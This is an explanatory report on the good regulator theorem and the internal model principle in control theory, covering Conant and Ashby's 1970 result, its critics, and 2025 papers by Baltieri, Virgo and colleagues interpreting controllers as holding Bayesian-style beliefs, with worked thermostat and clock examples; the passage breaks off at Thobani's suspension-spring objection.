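# Manuel Baltieri and colleagues on the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle

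## What did Conant and Ashby prove about regulators and models?

The good regulator theorem is a result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It concerns whether anything that controls a system must contain a model of that system. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, answered yes. Their examples ranged from air traffic around an airport to the living brain, which they said without reservation must model its environment. The control theorist W. M. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, quotes an earlier version of the idea from 1943 by Kenneth Craik, who described the nervous system as a calculating machine that can model external events. Conant and Ashby wanted to prove the idea.

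In 2025, Manuel Baltieri, Martin Biehl, Matteo Capucci and Nathaniel Virgo returned to the question in two papers. Baltieri was first author of *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, and Virgo was first author of *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Baltieri is at the Japanese company Araya, Biehl is at Cross Labs in Japan, and Virgo is at the University of Hertfordshire and the Earth-Life Science Institute in Tokyo. Capucci is an independent researcher also affiliated with the University of Strathclyde.

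### The vocabulary of control

A regulator, or controller, is a system that keeps some quantity within desired limits despite disturbances. In a heated house in winter, the regulator is the thermostat with its switch on the boiler. The plant is the thing being controlled, here the room, and the environment is the source of the disturbances, here the weather. In the set-up that Baltieri and colleagues take from control theory, the environment acts on the plant, the plant and the controller act on each other, and nothing acts on the environment. The environment is therefore an autonomous system, meaning that its next state depends only on its present state.

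A thermostat works in a closed loop. It measures the room's temperature, which its own heating has helped to produce, and switches the boiler on or off in response. A timer that runs the boiler from six to eight every morning works in an open loop, because the state of the room doesn't affect what it does. A controller with only an outdoor thermometer is also open-loop, because it responds to the weather but not to changes in the room, such as the heat lost when someone leaves a window open.

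Conant and Ashby made a similar distinction in different terms. They called a regulator "error-controlled" if it acts once the regulated quantity has started to go wrong, and "cause-controlled" if it acts on the disturbance itself. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain raises heat production when the blood temperature falls, which is error control. But if an experimenter blows ice-cold air past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. This is cause control. Conant and Ashby thought error control primitive, since it acts only after an error has occurred and so can never remove all variation. They wrote their theorem chiefly with cause control in mind, although they believed that much of it held for both.

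### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns three variables. S is the state of the system to be regulated, and it varies at random with fixed probabilities. R is the regulator's action. Z is the outcome, which is determined by S and R through some function Z = ψ(R, S). For a controller with an outdoor thermometer, S could be the outdoor temperature, R the boiler setting and Z the room temperature. The designer can adjust only the rule p(R|S), which gives the probability of each action for each value of S.

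What makes such a rule good? Conant and Ashby considered three criteria. One could name a set of good outcomes and ask that Z always fall within it, as when a hunter's shot has to hit the pheasant whatever the wind and the angle of flight. One could ask that the typical size of the error be small. They settled on a third, that the entropy of Z be as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

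H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes z and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The measure has the practical merit of applying to outcomes that one can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

The theorem also needs a notion of simplicity. Conant and Ashby say only that a rule without randomness is the simplest "in an obvious sense". Imran Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes the condition exact by selecting, among the regulators that minimise H(Z), those that also minimise H(R|S). H(R|S) is the conditional entropy of R given S, the average uncertainty about the regulator's action that remains when one knows the system's state, and it is zero exactly when the state determines the action.

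Conant and Ashby proved that if a regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible and, subject to that, makes H(R|S) as small as possible, then R is a deterministic function of S, so R = h(S) for some mapping h. They call the regulator a model of the system because its actions are then the system's states "seen through a mapping".

The proof has two steps. The first, which contains nearly all of the argument, shows that in any given state of S, all the actions an optimal regulator ever takes lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome z₂. In that state, it could take the action leading to whichever outcome is likelier overall slightly more often, and the other action slightly less often. (If the outcomes are equally likely, a shift either way works.) This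 would make the probabilities of z₁ and z₂ more unequal while keeping their sum the same, which always lowers entropy, so the original regulator could not have been optimal.

Alfred Harwood gives a numerical example of this in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. A system has three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator's action leads to z₁. In the third, the regulator picks at random between an action that leads to z₁ and one that leads to z₃. Outcome z₁ then has probability 5/6 and z₃ has probability 1/6, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes the action that leads to z₁, the entropy drops to zero.

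The second step removes the remaining randomness. Where several actions lead to the same outcome, the designer can keep one and discard the rest. This leaves Z, and therefore H(Z), unchanged. The rule is now the mapping h, which assigns one action to each state.

A small example, constructed for this report rather than taken from Conant and Ashby, shows why the second step needs its separate assumption. Let S be 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the regulator have three actions, a, b and c. When S is 1, both a and b succeed and c fails. When S is 2, only c succeeds. Suppose the regulator tosses a coin between a and b when S is 1 and takes c when S is 2. It succeeds every time, so H(Z) = 0 and no regulator can do better. But R is not a function of S, because two different actions occur when S is 1. The uncertainty about R is 1 bit when S is 1 and 0 when S is 2, so H(R|S) = 0.5 bit. If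 the regulator instead always takes a when S is 1, it still succeeds every time, but H(R|S) falls to 0 and R becomes a function of S.

### Gaps between the proof and the title

By Conant and Ashby's own standards, the coin-tossing regulator is good but is not a model, so the word "every" in their title is wrong. In their comments on the theorem, they acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but add that all of these are "unnecessarily complex". Virgo and colleagues therefore conclude that the paper does not show what its title claims, even on its own terms. Thobani also doubts the appeal to simplicity, because a regulator without noise may take more work to build than one with some noise. An engineer might well care about a kind of simplicity other than low H(R|S).

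Even granting the restriction to the simplest regulators, the conclusion is weak, because a function may be constant. Thobani imagines a golfer on ground sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole at any putter angle between 60 and 120 degrees. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's position only in the trivial sense that it is the same for every position, so nobody could learn anything about the hole from it. In their abstract, Conant and Ashby say the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which normally implies a one-to-one match, but their proof establishes a mapping that may send any number of system states to the same regulator state. They knew such terms were flexible, and remarked that adjusting the definitions could seemingly make almost any assertion true, including their title.

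Using entropy to define good regulation causes another problem, because a regulator can produce a perfectly predictable outcome that is always bad. In the example above, a regulator that takes c when S is 1 and a when S is 2 fails every time. Yet its outcome never varies, so H(Z) = 0, and each state has its own action, so R is a one-to-one function of S. By the 1970 definitions, it is an optimal regulator and a faithful model. Harwood repeats a similar example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote an earlier primer on the theorem, of a thermostat that reliably brings the room to 350°F. In Conant and Ashby's defence, Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that they may have regarded confining the outcome to a narrow range as the hard part of regulation, and the location of that range as a matter of choice. That is a fair description of many engineering problems, but it makes "good" mean less than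 the title suggests.

A more serious limitation, for anyone hoping to learn about brains, is that the regulator's rule, p(R|S), takes the true state of the system as its input. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits. The theorem applies only if the regulator has access to all ten, so it does not cover a regulator that receives only the first five. The proof also involves no memory. Conant and Ashby say that the variables can be defined to include earlier times, but their argument deals with one state, one action and one outcome. Such a regulator does not need to infer or remember anything, the two jobs for which one would ordinarily want a model, so a lookup table from states to actions would be enough. Harwood also points out that the result concerns the regulator's behaviour, the relation between its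 input and output, and places no further limit on how it works inside.

The thermostat, the usual illustration of the theorem, fits it badly. In the comments on Harwood's explanation, Richard Kennaway objected that a room thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is Z, whereas the theorem has R respond to S. Harwood proposed treating the thermostat as a chain of single steps, each with its own S, R and Z. Kennaway was not convinced, arguing that time is continuous and a room thermostat has no time step. Another commenter accepted the chain but pointed out that its arrows should run from one outcome to the next action, with none from S to R. Without that arrow, the thermostat falls outside the proof as written. This matters because most regulators that people build, and most in animals, work by feedback.

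### The critics and the slogan

Mathematicians were slow to criticize Conant and Ashby's paper publicly. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, tried to read it for a blog post in 2016 and got stuck. He complained that Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and do not clearly state their hypotheses or their conclusion, so he offered a guess at the core of the theorem instead of an exposition.

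John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, was harsher in a 2021 post, calling the title and summary perhaps the most misleading on any mathematics paper Wentworth had seen. If making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from some information about them, Wentworth argued, the claim is simply false. What the proof supports is an equivalence: an optimal regulator without needless noise behaves like one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it. Nothing follows about whether it does work out the state. Wentworth also accused Conant and Ashby of switching problems. Their first diagram has the disturbance reaching the regulator by a route of its own, so that the regulator would have to get from the disturbance to the right action, but in the proof the regulator has S itself. It could copy S to its output and count as a model. Conant and Ashby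 present their silence about the regulator's inputs as a strength, because it lets the theorem cover several arrangements. Wentworth's complaint is the better founded, since the silence removes the only part of the task that would call for modelling. (Wentworth went on to propose a repaired theorem, in which the regulator must store information before it knows what it will need.)

People still repeat the slogan despite all this. Harwood counts more than 1,700 citations of the 1970 paper, and Thobani finds psychologists who cite it as proof that the brain needs internal models for imagining possible futures, an ability the theorem does not cover. As recently as November 2026, *From Maps to Metabolism*, a critique of the idea that computation suffices for a mind, denied that the theorem tells us anything about consciousness but unnecessarily granted in full that regulation requires an internal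 model, giving the thermostat as an example.

The internal model principle in control theory is related to the slogan but rests on firmer proofs. The usual reference for it is a 1976 paper by Francis and Wonham. In Wonham's informal wording, a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it is meant to track. Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, stated a version for abstract automata, which are machines described only by their states and the transitions between them. Giulio Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, considers the 1970 theorem loose about both "model" and "goodness" and regards the internal model principle as its rigorous counterpart, precise within its scope. That scope depends on assumptions about the controller and its feedback, and the model is a copy of a process that unfolds over time.

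## When does a controller's internal model amount to a Bayesian belief?

Engineers built internal models into controllers decades before they had a general theory of them. Wonham gives a simple example in which a controller must bring a plant's output to a new constant level and hold it there. Without feedback, this works only if the controller's gain, the factor by which it multiplies the incoming signal, exactly matches the plant. Feedback with a gain of K removes the need for an exact match but leaves an error of 1/(1 + Ka/b) of the required change, where a and b are constants of the plant. If Ka/b is 9, the output falls short by a tenth of the change. Adding an integrator, which sums the error over time, brings the error to zero, even if K, a or b changes moderately.

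Once the error is zero, the integrator holds its output constant. The external signal in this task is also constant, so the two have the same dynamics, and in this sense the integrator is an internal model. To follow a sine wave without error, the controller would need a component that can produce a sine wave of that frequency by itself.

Nothing in this example looks like a belief. But when cognitive scientists talk about internal models, many often mean Bayesian ones, in which a brain assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and revises them as evidence arrives. In March 2025, Baltieri and colleagues asked whether the two notions are formally connected. Their paper uses category theory, a general mathematics of structure-preserving maps, but readers need only sets and functions to follow the main results.

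### A model as a map between systems

Let X be the set of states of an autonomous system, and let f be the rule that gives its next state. Let M and g be the states and the rule of a second autonomous system. For Baltieri and colleagues, M models X if there is a map μ from X to M with two properties. It is surjective, meaning that every state of M corresponds to at least one state of X, and it respects both dynamics:

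μ(f(x)) = g(μ(x)) for every state x in X.

Letting X take a step and then translating its new state into a state of M gives the same result as translating first and then letting M take the step.

A twelve-hour clock models a twenty-four-hour clock in this sense. The map sends both 3:00 and 15:00 to 3, and an hour later it sends both 4:00 and 16:00 to 4. A sign that reads "day" or "night" does not qualify, because its current reading alone does not determine its next one. "Day" is followed by "day" at noon but by "night" at dusk.

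The full definition also covers systems with inputs. It implies that a system that models an autonomous system must itself be autonomous, which matters for controllers.

### The four assumptions

Baltieri and colleagues derive two versions of the internal model principle from the following assumptions:

1. The environment, plant and controller form one coupled system. The controller receives the plant's full state, a restriction that Virgo and colleagues removed in their later theorem for embodied agents.
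2. The whole system ends up in the target states and stays there.
3. From then on, the controller runs without input, which makes it autonomous.
4. From then on, each state of the environment fixes the state of the whole system.

Under the first three conditions, the controller is a model of the whole system, including the environment, the plant and the controller itself. The map μ takes the overall state to the controller's part of it. Coupling provides this map, and regulation provides a set of states within which the system keeps running. Autonomy provides the equation, because the controller's next state can be computed from its present state alone.

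The proof is short because the assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion. By this definition, any component that runs by itself is a model of the larger system it belongs to. For example, a clock on the wall is a model of the room. Successful regulation determines where the controller has to be autonomous but does not make it autonomous, which it must be to count as a model.

Alfred Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* covers Wonham's version of the principle. When a reader asked whether the theorem was just assuming its conclusion, Harwood replied, "That sounds about right", and added that Wonham also claims that real controllers naturally meet the assumptions when they are working properly. How interesting the principle is therefore depends on how often real controllers meet those assumptions.

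### Do real controllers run without input?

The argument for autonomy is based on error feedback. Once the system is in a target state, the error is zero, so the controller receives no signal and runs on its own. Control theorists call this the "feedback structure" condition. Harwood found the name baffling at first, because a controller whose behavior doesn't depend on the state of the world seems like the opposite of feedback.

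Baltieri and colleagues consider the assumption quite strong and say that many control strategies violate it. Their example is a controller that works in the presence of noise and has some margin for error. A thermostat that must keep a room between 19 and 21 °C while people come and go needs to respond to the temperature even when it is in that range, its target states, or the room will drift out of it. Most practical regulation involves both noise and a tolerance, so the principle applies to far fewer cases than it appears to.

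Wonham tries to derive autonomy from robustness, which engineers have independent reasons to want. Wonham assumes that regulation remains perfect when the environment and the plant vary, and that these variations can take them through all their possible states without affecting the controller. If the controller's next state is the same throughout, it can depend only on the controller's present state. Wonham calls the assumption about the range of variation crucial, and it is demanding. The argument also still doesn't cover the noisy thermostat, because it assumes perfect regulation.

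### From the whole system to the environment alone

A controller can model the whole system without modeling its environment. For example, if the weather never changes and the controller contains a light that blinks on and off without affecting anything else, the environment has one state and the controller has two. A map from the environment's single state can reach only one of the controller's two states, so the controller does not model the environment, although it does model the whole system, which includes the light.

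The fourth assumption rules this out. If each environment state fixes the state of the whole system, it also fixes the state of the controller, which gives a map from environment to controller. Baltieri and colleagues present the result as a reformulation of a theorem by Hepburn and Wonham (1984), in *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds*. They describe the extra assumption as hard to motivate in practice and argue that the version about the whole system is the stronger result because it needs fewer assumptions. That version is more general, but as the blinking light illustrates, we may learn nothing from it about the environment, which is what most people want an internal model to describe.

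Wonham motivates the fourth assumption by comparing the environment to an active orchestra and the controller and plant to a passive audience that follows it. Many stable systems behave this way. The effect of their starting state gradually disappears, and the incoming signal alone determines their response. An ordinary thermostat doesn't behave this way, because in constant cold weather the room warms and cools as the boiler switches on and off, so one state of the weather corresponds to many states of the room and boiler.

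The assumption is also stronger than necessary. The controller has a model of the environment if each environment state determines the controller's state, even when the plant varies.

Baltieri and colleagues stress that the map belongs to a designer's or theorist's description of the systems. Under this map, the controller's workings reflect those of the system around it. Neither version of the theorem identifies a mechanism inside the controller.

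### Assigning beliefs to a machine

To connect such models with Bayesian reasoning, Baltieri and colleagues use an idea from Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. Bayesian filtering means updating beliefs about a hidden state that changes over time, as observations arrive. Let b(h) be the current probability that the hidden state is h. Let κ(h′, s | h) be the probability that a hidden state h produces observation s and changes to h′. After observing s, the new belief is

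b′(h′) = Σₕ b(h) κ(h′, s | h) / N,

where N is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An engineer would normally start with κ and build a machine to carry out this calculation. The 2021 paper reverses the order. Given a machine, is there some κ, together with an interpretation map from the machine's states to beliefs, for which the machine's changes of state always match the calculation?

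One of its examples is a machine that receives a series of heads and tails and stores only the difference between the two counts. An observer can interpret the machine as working out which of two biased coins is producing the series. Say one coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, and both are equally likely at the start. If heads lead by d, the odds on the first coin are 2ᵈ to 1. Each head raises d by one and doubles the odds, and each tail halves them, exactly as Bayes' rule requires. (The hidden variable here is constant, which makes this a special case of filtering.)

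The same machine can also be read as judging whether a coin lands heads three-quarters or one-quarter of the time. The odds are then 3ᵈ to 1, and the updates are just as consistent. Nothing in the machine's dynamics favours one reading over the other, although Virgo and colleagues allow that a designer's intention or an evolutionary history might. The beliefs also don't have to be true. If a device strictly alternates heads and tails, the machine updates in the same way, and its beliefs under both readings are consistent but wrong.

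### Turning the model round

The map μ runs from the modelled system to the model. Baltieri and colleagues turn it round, so that each state m of the model stands for the set of all states that μ sends to it:

μ⁻¹(m) = {x in X : μ(x) = m}.

Baltieri and colleagues interpret this set as a possibilistic belief, a list of possible states without probabilities. A twelve-hour clock showing 3 stands for the belief that the time is either 3:00 or 15:00. An hour later, the belief is that the time is 4:00 or 16:00.

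Their main theorem is that whenever one autonomous system models another in the control-theory sense, the modelling system has a consistent interpretation as a possibilistic Bayesian filter. A controller that satisfies the first three assumptions can therefore be assigned beliefs about the whole system, and one that satisfies all four can be assigned beliefs about the environment.

Filtering normally alternates between predicting and correcting, but this filter only predicts, because the model runs without input and observations never change its beliefs. To keep the interpretation consistent, the theorem attributes to the model a blurred view of how X behaves, in which the next state could be any state that μ does not distinguish from the true one. In the construction, the observation is the full present state of X. Someone who believed it was 3:00 or 15:00 and then learned that it was 15:00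 would normally conclude that the next hour was 16:00. Under the blurred dynamics, 15:00 can lead to either 4:00 or 16:00, so the observation makes no difference.

The beliefs also never overlap, because μ sends each state of X to only one state of the model. Bayesian beliefs in general have neither limitation. The coin machine's beliefs, for example, change with every toss and always give some probability to both coins. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that control theory's definition of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view, and that filtering interpretations are more general.

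The Bayesian reading helps to explain a remark in Wonham's 1976 paper on abstract automata. Wonham called the environment a "convenient fiction" that a designer uses to specify the disturbances a controller must handle. The environment can also be a fiction in the filtering interpretation, because it belongs to the model that an observer attributes to the controller and only has to satisfy the consistency equation.

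### A controller that tracks only odd and even

The following example, constructed for this report, satisfies all four assumptions. The environment cycles through the states 0, 1, 2 and 3. The plant is an error signal p, which is 1 when there is an error and 0 otherwise. The controller is a single bit c, which flips when p is 0 and keeps its value when p is 1. The next p is 1 only if the present p is 0 and c differs from the environment's parity, which is 0 for even states and 1 for odd ones. The target states are those in which p is 0.

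From the slowest kind of start, the system develops as follows:

| Step | Environment | Parity | Error p | Controller c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At step 1 the error is zero, but c does not match the parity, so the error returns. At step 3 c matches the parity. From then on the controller flips every time, the parity flips with it, and the error stays at zero. All sixteen starting states lead to this pattern within three steps.

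Once the system has settled, the controller needs no input, because its rule is to flip c. Each environment state also determines the other variables, since p is 0 and c is the state's parity. The controller is therefore a model of the environment, with a map that sends states 0 and 2 to c = 0, and states 1 and 3 to c = 1. Reversing this map gives the controller's beliefs. When c is 0, it believes the environment is in state 0 or 2, and when c is 1, it believes the environment is in state 1 or 3. These beliefs alternate, are always true and never overlap.

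All of this applies only from step 3. At step 1, c is 0 while the environment is in state 1, so the belief {0, 2} would be false. The error signal at step 2 corrects the controller by making it hold its value for one step. If anything in this system counts as learning from evidence, it happens during those early steps, which the theorem does not cover.

### Why other versions give a one-to-one map

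The controller in this example never distinguishes 0 from 2. Older versions of the principle exclude such cases with a further condition. Hepburn and Wonham require "a suitable observability condition", and Wonham requires the environment to be detectable. Detectability means that someone who knew the rules of the whole system but watched only the controller's states could eventually work out the system's starting state. Once the example has settled, it fails this test, because the controller alternates between 0 and 1 forever, beginning with 0, whether the environment starts in 0 or in 2.

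Detectability and autonomy together imply that the map is one-to-one. Suppose two different settled states of the whole system had the same controller state. Since the controller runs by itself, all its later states would also be the same in both cases. An observer could never tell the two apart, which contradicts detectability. Each controller state that occurs therefore corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, and so to one state of the environment. Baltieri and colleagues do not assume detectability, so their map may merge several environment states into one.

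Harwood treats detectability as a rule for labelling states rather than a property that a system might lack. If the difference between two states never affects the controller's behaviour, it is unreasonable to expect the controller to model that difference, and the states may as well share a label. Wonham likewise says that one could drop the detectability requirement by replacing the environment with its "observable factor". In the example, this merges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. The resulting environment alternates between even and odd, and the controller is an exact copy of it.

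The merger also removes the uncertainty from the controller's beliefs. When the map is one-to-one, each belief contains a single state, and the blurred dynamics become the true dynamics. The integrator's beliefs are already certain without any merging, because its output settles at a value proportional to the required level, so each value corresponds to only one level. Under the conditions that control theorists usually impose, the internal model therefore amounts to a belief that is always certain and correct.

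## In what sense does every good regulator have a model?

The internal model principle doesn't cover an ordinary thermostat, because a thermostat has to keep responding to the room. In August 2025, five months after the paper on that principle, Virgo and colleagues released a theorem that covers thermostats, animals and other regulators that act on incomplete information. They published it that October in the proceedings of a conference on artificial life, a field that studies living things through simulations and robots that behave like them.

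Researchers have built many agents that do their jobs with no apparent model. Valentino Braitenberg, for example, described simple vehicles whose sensors drive their motors directly. Such agents look like counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's slogan. Virgo and colleagues argue that an observer can still interpret every successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, although those beliefs may carry no useful information.

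### Agent, environment and good set

In this theorem, the environment is everything outside the agent, including what control theorists would call the plant. Time passes in steps and nothing is random. The agent has a state x and the environment has a state y. In each step:

1. The agent takes an action r(x), which depends only on its state.
2. The environment moves to a new state y′ and produces a sensor reading s. Both depend on y and on the action.
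3. The agent moves to a new state u(x, s), which depends on its old state and the reading.

The agent receives only the reading, not y itself. The agent and environment together form an autonomous system because the current pair (x, y) determines the next pair.

The good set G contains the pairs (x, y) for which the regulation task counts as satisfied. Because G is a set of pairs, it can express a condition on the environment or on the agent. A heating engineer would define G by the temperature of the room and ignore the state of the thermostat, while a biologist studying a mammal might define it by body temperature, which belongs to the agent, and ignore the weather.

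Whether the system stays in G depends on where it starts. Virgo and colleagues therefore look for a forward-closed set, which the system never leaves once it is inside. They call the agent a good regulator if some non-empty forward-closed set R lies inside G, and call R a regulating set. (In the 1970 theorem, R stood for the regulator's action.) An agent may have several regulating sets. The largest contains every starting pair from which the system stays in G forever.

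### Beliefs that change consistently

As in the earlier paper, a belief is a set of states the environment might be in, without probabilities. An interpretation map ψ assigns each agent state x a set ψ(x) of environment states. A set with one member expresses certainty, and the set of all environment states expresses complete ignorance. The empty set is a contradiction, since no environment state would make the belief true.

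Suppose a person knows that the environment is in some state in a set B, takes action a and then receives reading s. The person can work out where each state in B would lead, and discard the results that would have come with a different reading. What remains is

update(B, a, s) = {y′ : some y in B leads to y′ and s under action a}.

Virgo and colleagues also allow the person to forget. Someone who has worked out that the temperature is 20 degrees may choose to remember only that it is between 19 and 21, if that is enough for the task. Forgetting can add states to a belief but can never remove one that might be true. The map ψ is therefore a consistent belief map if, for every agent state x and every reading s,

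update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)),

where ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand one. The left side is what a perfect reasoner would conclude, and the right side is the belief that goes with the agent's next state. If the old belief rules out a reading, the left side is empty and the condition holds automatically.

Consistency alone does not rule out any agent, because an observer could assign complete ignorance to every state and no reading would contradict it. The definition becomes restrictive when it includes the agent's goal. A second map, φ, assigns to each agent state x the environment states that satisfy the agent's goal when it is in x. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a "subjective good regulator" if ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x and at least one ψ(x) is non-empty. That is, whatever state the agent is in, its belief implies that it is meeting its goal,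 and at least one of its beliefs is not a contradiction.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that R is a regulating set for the good set G exactly when the following beliefs and goals make the agent a subjective good regulator of the same environment:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}.

The belief in state x is thus the set of environment states that R pairs with x. The proof matches the conditions one by one:

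- R is forward-closed if every pair (x, y) in it leads to another pair in it. In terms of ψ, this means that whenever y is in ψ(x), the next environment state y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). The states y′ that can arise from ψ(x) along with a given reading s are exactly update(ψ(x), r(x), s), so this is the consistency condition.
- R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty.
- R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x.

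This argument doesn't require the agent to run without input or the environment to fix the agent's state. It also works when the agent regulates only itself. In that case φ(x) contains every environment state if the agent's body is in good condition and none if it isn't, but the beliefs are still about the environment. Virgo and colleagues conclude informally that every good regulator of itself must have a model of its environment, which they consider perhaps surprising. Spelling out the belief makes this less surprising. If R is the largest regulating set, ψ(x) contains exactly the environment states in which an organism in state x would stay healthy indefinitely, so the organism believes, roughly, that it is somewhere it can survive.

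### One thermostat, two sets of beliefs

The following thermostat, constructed for this report, has two states, "on" and "off". When the heating is on, the temperature rises by 1 degree per step, and when it is off, the temperature falls by 1 degree. The sensor then reads "low" at 20 or below and "high" at 21 or above. A low reading switches the heating on and a high reading switches it off. The good range is 19 to 22. From each starting point in that range, one step has these results:

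| Heating | Temperature | Next temperature | Reading | Next heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | low | on |
| on | 20 | 21 | high | off |
| on | 21 | 22 | high | off |
| on | 22 | 23 | high | off |
| off | 19 | 18 | low | on |
| off | 20 | 19 | low | on |
| off | 21 | 20 | low | on |
| off | 22 | 21 | high | off |

Two of these starting points, "on" at 22 and "off" at 19, lead straight out of the good range. The other six lead only to one another, so they form the largest regulating set. This set gives "on" the belief {19, 20, 21} and "off" the belief {20, 21, 22}. Both lie within the goal, {19, 20, 21, 22}.

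To check one update, suppose the heating is on. One step of heating changes the possible temperatures from {19, 20, 21} to {20, 21, 22}. If the reading is then low, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the temperature is exactly 20. The thermostat stays on, and the belief that goes with "on" is {19, 20, 21}. The update is consistent because this set contains 20, but it loses the information that the temperature is exactly 20. Two states leave little room for such distinctions. The thermostat also enters "on" after a low reading with the heating off, which would leave a perfect reasoner with {19, 20}.

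Another, much smaller regulating set contains only two pairs, "on" at 20 and "off" at 21, each of which leads to the other. This set gives "on" the belief {20} and "off" the belief {21}. Under this interpretation, the thermostat is always certain and forgets nothing. If it starts with the heating on at 19, its belief is false, and the belief also rules out the next reading. An observer who used the larger set would describe the same start as a true but vague belief. The wiring gives no reason to prefer either description, and the device has seven other regulating sets, each with its own beliefs.

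The two sets also show the difference between having a model and being one, a distinction that Virgo and colleagues borrow from the cognitive scientists Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris. The thermostat is a model in the earlier paper's sense only if it runs as a simplified copy of the larger system, with its present state determining its next one. It does this on the two-pair set, where "on" and "off" alternate. On the six-pair set, "on" at 19 leads to "on" but "on" at 20 leads to "off", so the thermostat has a model without being one. Its beliefs there also overlap, which beliefs in the earlier paper could not do.

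### What the theorem leaves out

The sets ψ(x) are just R grouped by the agent's state. Anyone who knows R and the rules of the system therefore learns nothing new from the beliefs, and the theorem does not constrain how the agent works inside.

Suppose we replace the thermostat with a timer that switches the heating on and off at alternate steps and ignores the sensor. The timer's largest regulating set consists of the same six pairs, so an observer can assign it the same beliefs. But in a room at 10 degrees, the thermostat would keep heating until it reached the good range, while the timer would alternate between 10 and 11 forever. Both still count as good regulators because the definition requires only one suitable starting point. In their work on the internal model principle, Baltieri and colleagues required the system to reach its target states from every starting point. The new theorem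 covers more regulators partly because its requirement is weaker.

The theorem also covers only deterministic systems in discrete time, so an observer has to treat draughts and visitors as part of the environment's state, with a fixed future. Virgo and colleagues expect no difficulty extending the theorem to systems with several possible next states, but they don't see an obvious way to extend it to probabilities. One obstacle is that if every step carried a small chance of a very large draught, no set of states inside the good range would be certain to hold the system, so no thermostat would count as a good regulator. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) develops a related theory for random processes, in which an agent's states combine beliefs and values.

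The environment in the theorem also doesn't have to be the real one. If an agent would succeed in some environment, an observer can interpret it as having a model of that environment, wherever the agent is. In this sense, a thermostat still in its box has a model of every room it could control. The observer may also prefer a model simpler than the full environment. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) construct models that cover only the actions an agent can take, which in their example reduces an infinite number of states to six.

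An observer's ability to interpret the agent as having a model doesn't imply that the agent must contain one. Zhuravlev (2026), in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers*, applies the theorem to a speculative cosmology and concludes that observers in it must maintain internal models. The theorem doesn't support this conclusion, and Zhuravlev's definition of an observer's prediction error already assumes an internal model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), a paper on theorems under which agents must have richer models, distinguishes between controllers that can be written in terms of beliefs and tasks that require predictive internal states.

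### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues test their theorem on a doorstop, which counts as a good regulator because it keeps the door open. The doorstop has only one state, so it always has the same belief, that the environment is in R, a set of states from which the door stays open. This belief is consistent because the system never leaves R.

They call this interpretation trivial. The belief may describe a complicated set of states, but it doesn't vary with the state of the doorstop, and they see no need to take it seriously. In the earlier paper, Baltieri and colleagues defined a trivial model more formally, as one of two parts of a system that never affect each other. In this sense, a light that blinks by itself in a corner of the room is a trivial model of the whole room.

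At the other extreme is a detective, who searches for clues and questions witnesses. What the detective knows determines where they look next, and so what evidence they find. Virgo and colleagues expect the theorem to yield beliefs that reflect the detective's real knowledge and rule out suspects as the case proceeds. They describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment and suggest that many systems of interest, including some apparently model-free agents in artificial life, lie between the two extremes.

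They therefore reply that these agents do have models, some of which are trivial. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designing a regulator has to begin with building a model. Their reply to the counterexamples is consistent, but it gives up much of what made the slogan interesting. Virgo and colleagues offer no measure of triviality or intertwinedness, so we can't use the theorem to place a given animal or machine on the scale. A good measure would probably need some care, because the timer's beliefs change with its state, unlike the doorstop's, but no reading ever affects them.

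### The spring and the rock

Thobani, a researcher at Stanford University, had objected in the journal *Synthese* in 2024 that the older results rely on a trivial definition, meaning one that admits many cases that plainly don't belong. Thobani's main example is a bicycle's suspension spring.

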